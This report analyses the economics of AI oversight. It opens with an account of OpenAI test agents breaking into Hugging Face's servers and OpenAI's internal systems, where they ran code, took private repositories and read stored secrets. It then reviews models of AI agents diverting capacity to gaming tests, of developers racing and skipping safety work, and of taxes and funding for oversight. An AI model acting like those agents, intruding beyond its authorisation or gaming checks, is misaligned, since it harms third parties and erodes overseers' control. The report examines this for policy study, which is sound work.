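OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that got stuck searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

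According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which left some of the work to people who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own computers instead.

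Hugging Face's disclosure does not estimate the cost of the damage. The company asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents did, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that he wanted the computing power for developing better cyber defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage either (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

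The harm to OpenAI itself was mostly delayed research and lost staff time. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, but the company says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought during many training runs. Running them on these tests might have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI did not do so. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, OpenAI seems to have lacked a strong enough incentive to use its oversight tools everywhere, more than it lacked the tools.

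### How prices restrain AI agents

Market prices might restrain AI agents even when their owners can't. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this possibility in a theoretical model. Each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity. Its agent uses some for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, while the owner values only profit.

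Diversion also endangers other firms. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the higher the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's income. The agent takes this chance as given and diverts capacity until

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting one more unit, where m is the share of profit firms expect to keep after allowing for the shared loss. The right side is the agent's gain in score. ψ measures how much the agent values the score, b is the capacity it already diverts, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

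If agents everywhere divert more, firms have a smaller supply of useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which raises the left side of the equation and discourages further diversion. Pinter calls this price discipline.

More diversion makes a shared loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit and m falls. The agent's score does not fall, because an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. Useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to cheating.

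These two forces can lead the same economy to very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's examples, a shared loss destroys 99% of income, and agents may divert either 3% or 87% of capacity. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable. At 3%, the chance of a shared loss is about 14%. At 87%, useful work is so scarce that one more unit would earn about five times as much as before, but firms expect to keep only about 2% of their profits, so agents have little reason to do more of it.

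### Why firms may build too much AI

Pinter then lets the owners choose how much AI capacity to install. A single firm is too small to affect wages or the shared risk, so its owner ignores both effects. When all firms expand together, they change both. Starting from the amount of capacity that owners choose for themselves, the effect of a little more capacity on human welfare is the sum of three gaps between the social and private returns:

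price gap = β(k⁰ − μ)

incentive gap = β(k − k⁰)

direct risk gap = β × q′ × ln ρ × x

β is the weight people give to future welfare. μ is the extra profit that an owner expects from another unit of capacity, as a share of output. k⁰ is the proportional rise in output when all firms expand and the chance of a shared loss stays the same, and k is the rise once that chance has changed too. In the last line, x is the extra diversion that another unit of capacity causes, q′ is how fast diversion raises the chance of a loss, and ρ is the share of income that survives one. Because ρ is below one, its logarithm is negative.

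The price gap arises because wages rise when all firms expand. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. The incentive gap arises because this extra diversion makes a shared loss more likely, which encourages agents to divert even more. The direct risk gap is the greater danger of losing income, and of the three it most closely resembles what happened to Hugging Face.

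In an economy with one sector, all three gaps are negative if agents divert some capacity and the feedback from shared risk isn't strong enough to grow without limit. Firms then build too much AI. In Pinter's illustration, they install 1 unit of capacity, while welfare would be highest at 0.86.

### Moving money from capacity to verification

Owners in an extended version of the economic model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Pinter finds that they don't always buy too little, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms.

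If every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, output grows and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which undoes some of the improvement. An individual owner doesn't foresee this, so they overestimate what verification will achieve and would buy slightly too much of it if firms shared no risk. When firms do share risk, verification also protects other firms, and whether owners buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger.

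The result is clearer if firms pay for the extra verification by installing less AI. At the owner's preferred mix, the last dollar spent on verification produces as much useful work as the last dollar spent on capacity. Moving a little money from capacity to verification therefore leaves useful output about the same, but agents divert less, so everyone gains from the lower chance of a shared loss.

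In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 37% of capacity. If all firms verified enough to reduce the weight agents put on the score by 1%, and paid for it by installing 0.45% less capacity, diversion would fall by about 1.2% under Pinter's formulas. Extra verification without the cut in capacity would raise welfare by only about half as much. It would lower welfare if the chance of a shared loss rose with diversion less than about a quarter as fast as in the example.

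This suggests that the balance between AI oversight and capacity may matter more than total spending on oversight. A subsidy for verification wouldn't necessarily produce the same gain, because firms might take the money without reducing capacity. Pinter notes that a subsidy would need a separate calculation.

### When more AI capacity helps

Adding a second sector can reverse the case for less AI. Pinter imagines a product that combines software with a consumer device. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price makes honest work more rewarding for the software agents.

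In the numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the sector with little diversion returns so much of the other sector's capacity to useful work that total diversion falls. Welfare rises, and about 94% of the gain comes from the price gap, which is now positive. Expanding the sector with heavy diversion still lowers welfare.

Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly agents in each sector value their scores. Expanding the better-behaved sector raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other. With the example's labour share, an elasticity of substitution of 3.5 or more rules it out.

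Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for plausible figures. Each model was asked three times to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, that the chance of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply much higher chances of a shared loss, 68% and 83%. Because the models themselves supplied the low diversion figures, the central results largely repeat their guesses, and none of these figures is evidence about how real agents behave.

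Pinter's firms are also each too small to influence the others. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so each has to consider what its rivals will do.

### Two developers in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers for a large prize. In every round, each developer either does safety work, which costs money and slows its progress, or skips that work. The developers split the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that always skips safety work may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

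Suppose safety work costs 1 per round, current products bring in 10, and the prize is worth 100 per round at normal speed. Skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% chance of disaster. The table gives one developer's expected gain per round.

| | Rival does safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does safety work | 54 | 3 |
| Developer skips it | 78 | 40 |

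Each developer gets more by skipping, whatever its rival does. But if both skip, each gets 40, when each would have got 54 if both had been careful.

The prize creates this problem. If it were worth less than about 1.3 per round, a developer would do better by doing safety work, whatever its rival did. If it were worth more than 4 per round, a developer would always do better by skipping that work. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other. A larger prize also makes any fixed penalty less effective, because a developer gains more by skipping safety work while its rival does it. That gain is 24 with a prize of 100 and 49 with a prize of 200.

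Han and colleagues consider only two developers, but the temptation to skip safety work would be stronger with more. If five careful developers share the prize, each gets 20 per round, while a developer that is the only one to skip safety work can still expect 75. Leaving aside income from current products and the cost of safety work, the probability of a disaster would have to be above 87% to deter that developer, compared with 67% when there are only two.

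A large lead, by contrast, encourages safety work. Both developers start level in Han and colleagues' model, but suppose one is so far ahead that it would win even at the slower speed that safety work requires. Against a rival that skips safety work, the leader's payoff would be 103 if it did the work and 77.5 if it skipped it. A small lead gives less reason to be careful, because the rival could overtake the leader by skipping safety work.

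The speed gained by skipping precautions also matters. When the prize is large, Han and colleagues find that private and joint interests conflict if the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is how many times faster a developer becomes by skipping precautions. At 1.5 times the speed, this range is 33% to 78%. At 1.1 times, it is 9% to 70%. A 75% chance of disaster would therefore make careful development spread on its own at 1.1 times the speed but not at 1.5. Faster oversight tools could bring about this change by reducing the time a developer saves when it goes without them.

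Below the range, Han and colleagues conclude that skipping is better for everyone, but their model counts only the developers and leaves out any harm a disaster does to outsiders. If the chance of disaster in the example were 25%, each developer would get 60 when both skip, 6 more than when both are careful. If a disaster also did more than 24 in harm to outsiders, the expected harm to them would be larger than that gain.

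### Penalties and rewards

Han and colleagues then test whether developers could get each other to do safety work. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Some careful developers penalize a rival that skipped safety work in the previous round, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. The penalty slows both the rival and the developer that imposes it.

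If the penalty is harsh enough to halt both the punisher and the developer it punishes, a punisher in the example that is equally likely to meet another punisher or a developer that skips safety precautions would average 26.5 per round. A developer that skips precautions would average 20, so punishing spreads. Without penalties, careful developers would average 28.5 and those that skip precautions would average 59. Han and colleagues find that, with a large prize, penalties this harsh favour safety across the whole range in which private and joint interests conflict.

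Penalties can also slow development when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They find that rewards avoid this problem. A developer can reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the rival, and in several scenarios this makes development both safer and faster. The added speed is a drawback if the danger comes partly from how fast automation advances.

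Han and colleagues added developers that start carefully and then copy their rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity often sustains cooperation in other games, but it did not make the race any safer. A promise to be careful as long as others are may therefore be worth little unless something stronger backs it up.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's conduct fits the race model only partly. After the break-in, it paused some training without waiting for rivals to do the same, and in August it wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include "pacing capabilities when needed". A developer that always put speed first would have done neither. But OpenAI had just discovered that its agents could take over part of its own research infrastructure, and the model predicts more caution when the danger to the developer itself is high.

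Anthropic's policy on pausing fits the race model better. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, a developer can be cautious when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic may also have had a less selfish reason, since a pause by one company does little for the public if its rivals carry on.

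By September some developers wanted to slow down together. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

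A developer probably loses less speed by letting in evaluators than by slowing its research, so the race model would predict that companies let in evaluators first and ask for agreement on the rest. Companies that sincerely want to slow down but can't do it alone would likely do the same.

Agreement would be hard to reach. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If the others slowed down and Meta did not, Meta would be like the developer that gets 78 in the table.

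### Whether reputation, staff and customers reward safety

The table leaves out the customers, employees and public trust that a careless developer may lose. In the example, these losses would have to exceed 24 per round, about a quarter of the prize, to make safety work the better choice against a careful rival. Against a careless rival, they would have to exceed 37, slightly more than a third of the prize. Such losses would be large but are possible.

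Customers clearly have some influence. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure during the hacking test when it added the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Customers already had this protection, but OpenAI had left it out of the internal test, where a failure was more likely to hurt someone else. It did so partly for a legitimate reason, which was to learn what the models could do with fewer restrictions.

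If researchers left a careless developer, it might lose some of the speed it gained by skipping safety work. In the example, though, its speed would have to fall from 1.5 times normal to about 1.03 times, losing nearly all of the advantage, before being careful became the better choice against a careful rival. The departure of a few irreplaceable people might slow it that much, but this is hard to know in advance.

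Evidence on reputational costs is limited. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in the "millions". Even tens of millions would be small for OpenAI, where an executive reportedly proposed paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, but lasting damage to trust could cost far more.

A bad accident can also hurt careful developers. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the break-in and would apply to all large developers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A company can't fully protect itself from such laws by being careful, so it has a reason to put pressure on careless rivals.

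A developer's reputation suffers only if people know it caused the harm. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet, customers and employees might have had no reason to react.

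## Taxes on automation and the price of computing power

Taxes affect what companies pay for workers, machines and computing power, so governments can use them to change what companies build. Some economists argue that the American tax system encourages companies to automate work even when a machine is hardly better than a person. Removing this incentive might push research in other directions, possibly including oversight.

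### How the tax system treats workers and machines

An effective tax rate is the share of the value of a worker or machine that goes to tax rather than to the worker or the machine's owner. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated this rate for both. For labour, they added payroll taxes of 15.3% to income taxes of about 10%. They also allowed for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents per dollar the employer spends. The result is 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the government support that people lose when they take a job.

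The tax rate on machines depends on the company's legal form, whether it borrowed to buy them, and how quickly it can deduct the cost. Suppose a company that pays tax at 21% buys a machine for $1,000. Deducting the whole cost immediately saves $210 in tax. If the company has to spread the deduction evenly over ten years, the same $210 is worth only about $171 today at an interest rate of 4.4%.

When a company can deduct a machine's cost immediately, the government in effect pays 21% of that cost and takes 21% of the machine's earnings, so the company tax no longer discourages the purchase. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can deduct the interest too, which can turn the tax into a subsidy. In 2011, when American law temporarily allowed immediate deduction, companies paid an average of 26.4% in tax and their lenders paid about 17%. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the subsidy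 for a machine bought with borrowed money was nearly 10% of its return.

On average, the effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions explain about half of the fall up to the 2010s. Other accounts of the research make the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital look wider. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labour rate above 28.5%. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, puts the capital rate at 5% in the 2000s and 2010s.

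The 2017 law allowed full immediate deduction only through 2022, and the allowance then shrank each year. In July 2025 Congress made the full deduction permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and AI chips and servers qualify. The act also let companies deduct the cost of research in the United States at once instead of over five years. A company gets the same research deduction whether its researchers work on oversight or automation.

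Most firms that use AI rent it from a provider and can deduct the fee immediately, just as they deduct wages. For them, the main tax advantage of AI is that they pay no payroll tax on it.

### Whether machines need a higher tax

Suppose a worker does a job for $100, of which $25.50 goes to tax, and a machine can do it for $98. The company saves $2 by automating, but if the worker can't find another job, the government loses the $25.50. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", because it displaces people but hardly raises productivity.

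Some economists have estimated which taxes would be best for welfare while raising the same revenue. They also consider an automation tax that would apply only to tasks where people still have an advantage over machines.

| | Taxes in the 2010s | Best taxes | 2010s taxes plus an automation tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour | 25.5% | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Tax on equipment and software | 10% | 26.7% | 10% |
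| Automation tax | – | – | 10.2% |
| Change in employment | – | +4.0% | +1.1% |
| Change in net output | – | +0.4% | −0.1% |

Under the automation tax, a company replaces a worker only if doing so cuts the cost of the task by more than about 10%, so it wouldn't use the $98 machine. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend this tax only if the government can't set the other taxes correctly. It differs from a general robot tax because it wouldn't apply to machines that are much better than people at a task, and the government might have reason to subsidize those.

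These results depend on how much investment shrinks when taxes on it rise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% fall in what investors keep after tax reduces the supply of capital by 0.65%. In a reply published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick points to estimates of 6% to 14%, which would weaken the case for taxing capital. He also notes that an immediate deduction affects only the timing of a company's tax savings. In the $1,000 example, an immediate deduction is worth $39 more than a delayed one, but only about $19 more at a 2% interest rate.

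Zwick cites studies in which employment stayed the same or rose in places that benefited more from immediate deductions. This counts against the claim that cheap machines displace workers, although one study found that companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates and warns that a higher tax on machinery would slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument overlooks what else workers can do once a machine takes over a task such as running a shop's checkout.

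The practical objection is probably the most serious for AI. Lawrence Katz, who also replied to the paper, doubts that tax authorities could tell which investments displace workers, especially within a category as broad as software. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their purchases. A firm's bill from Anthropic could look the same whether it used Claude to draft letters for an employee to correct or to send letters with no employee involved.

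### Steering innovation towards workers

Taxes could also influence which technologies companies develop. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume that more effort on automation leaves less for inventions that give people new tasks. Under that assumption, redirecting research towards such inventions can be worthwhile even if the taxes on labour and capital are already right.

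Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask which innovations a government should encourage if it cares about workers' incomes. Korinek (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, an earlier set of slides, gives a formula for the tax on a technology:

tax = −sum over all inputs of (effect on the input's pay × covariance between need and ownership)

The inputs include labour and capital. Need means how much an extra dollar is worth to a person, and the covariance is positive when people who supply more of an input also tend to need money more. That is usually true of labour, so the formula supports taxing inventions that lower wages and subsidising those that raise them. Google Maps, which helps a driver do her job, is one of Korinek's examples of technology that increases the use of labour. A driverless taxi would reduce it.

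Suppose an invention earns an investor $120 and costs a worker $100, and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to the worker. Without compensation, the invention does more harm than good. If the government can move money from the investor to the worker without waste, it should allow the invention and compensate her, which leaves the investor $20. But if a third of the money is lost in the transfer, the investor has to pay $150 to compensate her, more than the invention earned. Korinek and Stiglitz accordingly find that steering is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient.

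They also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but beyond a critical point redistribution does more for people. Steering should then focus increasingly on human well-being instead of workers' productivity. Oversight tools that protect the public fit the goal of well-being better than the goal of raising wages.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) makes more specific proposals and defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. In one of its examples, an airline could buy an AI system that guides an untrained person through aircraft repairs, or one that helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults. Both systems keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

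Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies underinvest in such tools because they expect to earn more from automation, because past research favours it, and because the AI community is attached to the goal of building machines that surpass people at everything. Their nine policy proposals include changing how the tax code treats investment, funding useful AI through grants, using AI to support staff in healthcare and education, and protecting workers' expertise from companies that would copy it without payment. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that these proposals have a clear target. In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, he complains that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper. A tax authority would need a much more precise definition than an economist does.

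Some oversight tools would meet Acemoglu and colleagues' definition. Software that lets an expert inspect an AI system's reasoning makes her expertise more valuable and may create a new kind of job. A monitor that runs without staff does neither, and it could even make workers easier to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, partly because it is unreliable. If a monitor made AI reliable enough to work alone, employers would have less need for people to work with it. Policies that favour workers can therefore conflict with policies that favour oversight.

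### Would taxing automation produce oversight tools?

A tax on automation could move research into oversight, into other products that help workers, or abroad, or it could reduce research overall. The case for a shift to oversight is the weakest. Higher fuel taxes encouraged research on electric cars because drivers can buy them instead of petrol cars. Monitors are not a substitute for AI agents in this way. If a tax led companies to give agents 20% fewer tasks, monitor makers that charge by the task would lose 20% of their sales.

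The tax also does little to make a company check its agents' work. In the earlier example, an agent cost $5 per task and a human check cost $60. A $1 tax on the agent adds $1 per task whether or not the company checks the work, so the company has no new reason to check. A tax on all AI use would also make AI monitors more expensive. A government could tax only unchecked work, but it would then need to verify that the checks took place and were done well.

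A shift towards products that help workers is more plausible, since an assistant for mechanics can compete directly with a system that replaces them. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo note that in the four decades after the Second World War there was less automation and more technology that made people productive, and that higher taxes on machines may have played a part. But this is only a correlation, and neither they nor their critics cite direct evidence on whether a tax moved research from automation to assistance.

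Evidence that taxes change how much firms invest is much stronger. Zwick and James Mahon estimated in 2017 that most firms invest about 1.5% less when the share they keep after tax falls by 1%. At that rate, raising the tax on equipment from 5% to 10% would reduce investment by about 8%. This estimate covers purchases of machines, but developers would probably do less automation research if they expected fewer sales.

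It is less certain how much activity would leave the country. Katz worries that capital moves easily across borders, and he cites French research in which automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition but not in others. A study of wealth taxes in Switzerland attributed about a quarter of the response to people or money moving between cantons, though AI developers might behave very differently. A tax on data centres gives developers a reason to build them abroad, while a tax on AI sold to domestic customers is harder to escape by moving servers.

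A tax on automation would therefore most likely reduce the activity it covers and cause some shift towards tools for workers. That could still reduce danger if the danger comes from too much AI capacity, as in Pinter's model, but it would not by itself create a market for oversight.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Developers use computing power for both capabilities and safety, so a change in its price affects both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers competing for a prize. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster destroys the prize and harms every developer.

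performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with a safety of 19 avoids one 19 times out of 20. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly more computing improves the results. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When θ is large, developers face a large safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance they accept to make a system safe, not a tax paid to a government.

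Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and capability. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16%, because the added capability raises the risk more than the extra safety work lowers it.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example, and raises it if θ is smaller. A tax on computing has the opposite effect. These effects can be modest. For example, two developers might each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each of them as much as the prize is worth. Under the paper's equations, doubling the price of computing reduces the overall chance of a disaster from just under 10% to about 9% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to nearly 11% if θ is 0.5.

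The case for a computing tax therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. This might suggest that θ is small. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that more autonomous models can be harder to control, but one model isn't enough to determine whether θ is above the threshold.

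### Subsidizing one developer

A government or cloud company could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of a disaster falls towards zero if computing becomes cheap enough for one developer alone, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk by making the developer more capable without ending the race. The result also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that earned more from a more capable system would still want to improve performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

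A developer that thinks safety takes a lot of work will do more safety work than one that thinks a little is enough. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the first developer does more good than subsidizing the second if their beliefs differ enough and only the winner of their race can cause a disaster, because the subsidy makes the more careful developer more likely to win.

If the difference in beliefs is modest, subsidizing the careful developer can be the worse choice. The finding also doesn't hold if each developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, because the careless rival remains dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in fits the second case better, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test.

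When developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, rather than about how costly safety is, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. Having a lead reduces its pressure to cut corners, while its more worried rival is reluctant to cut them even when it falls behind.

If developers differ only in how productive they are at improving performance, and θ is moderately high, the subsidy should go to the more productive one. At still higher values of θ, the best policy in Jensen and colleagues' example is no subsidy.

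Jensen and colleagues assume that computing is the only input, that developers know each other's abilities and beliefs, and that no developer can enter or leave the race. They tested their claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. A real government would have to find out what each developer believes, but any developer that wanted cheap computing could claim to find safety difficult.

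### Current taxes and subsidies on AI computing

Most existing American policy makes computing cheaper. Besides the federal deduction for chips and servers, many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Neither tax break depends on what the owner uses the computing for. The US National Science Foundation was more selective when it launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time, and its first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI.

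Proposals to tax AI have been less concrete. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a "token tax" to share AI's gains. The government might take about 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff recommended a robot tax on large companies.

A 3% tax would barely affect automation. Even if the provider passed on the whole tax, a $5 agent would cost about $5.15, compared with $100 for a person. But on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, the tax would have raised about $1 billion, roughly three and a half times what investors put over the same period into the six oversight and security vendors counted earlier. How the government spent the money would therefore probably matter more for oversight than the tax itself.

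## Grants, prizes and purchase commitments

A government that raised $1 billion from a tax on AI revenue would still have to decide how to use the money to get oversight tools built. It could pay researchers in advance, reward them when they succeed, or make developers spend more of their own money. Philanthropists, who already fund much of the independent research on AI safety, face similar choices.

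### How much money there is now

The best public figures are for philanthropy. The amounts in *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025, with about $1.8 billion expected in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
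| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |

Many of these figures are estimates. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only the grants it has made public. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so unpublished grants could add a good deal to the total. The 2026 figure for Longview doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to each other. The totals cover AI safety as a whole, so they include much more than oversight tools, such as work on policy, training for new researchers and the welfare of AI systems.

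Counting what organizations spend, instead of what funders give, creates other problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) is a set of notes by a contractor for MATS, a research training programme, who tried to count the field's staff and budgets. One charity in the notes helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and also manages expenses for 26 research groups, so adding up all the budgets would count some dollars more than once. Another trains young researchers in many fields, and only 10% to 25% of its work concerns AI.

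The hardest company to classify is Safe Superintelligence, which is secretive, has raised $3 billion in two years and has perhaps 50 employees. Counting it as a safety organization rather than another AI developer makes the total far larger.

Developers' own safety spending is the biggest gap in the figures. Estimates rely on guesses about how many employees work on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) compares the investment to a rounding error, based on a journalist's rough count. Headcounts leave out computing costs, and it is often unclear whether an engineer who makes a model more reliable is working on safety or on the product. There is no comparable total for governments either.

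Philanthropists spend far less than AI developers spend on research, even by a generous estimate. The Information reported that OpenAI alone spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. That figure includes OpenAI's own safety research, but it is about twelve times what the listed philanthropists gave in the whole year.

### How much a rich society would choose to spend

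Clancy's case that richer societies shift towards safety draws on the economist Charles Jones. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, an early version of a paper published in 2016, starts with a model of research as Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. It will probably raise consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it will kill everyone in that generation. People do the research if, approximately,

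g > π/(1 − π) × (value of life/consumption)

The value of life here means how much consumption people would trade for a period of being alive. Whether it rises faster than consumption depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them.

If research would raise consumption by 2% and life is worth four times consumption, people will accept up to about a 0.5% chance of disaster. If γ is 2 and consumption doubles, life becomes worth nine times consumption and they will accept only 0.22%. After another doubling, they will accept 0.1%. If research stays equally dangerous, they will eventually give up research. But if γ is 0.5, life is always worth twice consumption, and people will accept a 1% risk however rich they get.

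Jones then lets scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, such as seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. Mortality falls as people buy more safety, at a rate set by β. In the best allocation,

workers in safety/workers in consumption = β × mortality × (value of life/consumption)

Growth raises this ratio by making life more valuable, but lowers it by leaving less mortality to remove. In the long run, the shift towards safety continues only if γ is greater than 1 + β. For example, if β is 0.5 and γ is 2.5, the ratio doubles each time consumption and safety both double. With β still at 0.5 but γ at 1.2, the ratio falls by about 19% each time.

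Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to catastrophes that would end civilization. In their model, better technology raises both possible consumption and risk, and society can give up some consumption to be safer:

consumption = technology × x

annual risk is proportional to technology^α × x^β

x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while giving up half of consumption cuts it by three quarters. People who are poor keep everything, and risk rises as technology improves. Once they are rich enough, they give up a growing share of consumption and risk starts to fall. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough that civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely, about 65% in the simulation. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain sooner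 or later.

The simulation is a poor guide to current budgets. It sets today's risk at 0.1% a year, and its optimal safety spending is zero for roughly another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this period of zero spending may be unappealing and note that it disappears if the first dollar spent on safety is effective enough.

They also argue that faster growth can make civilization safer by shortening the dangerous stage before it is rich enough to protect itself. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

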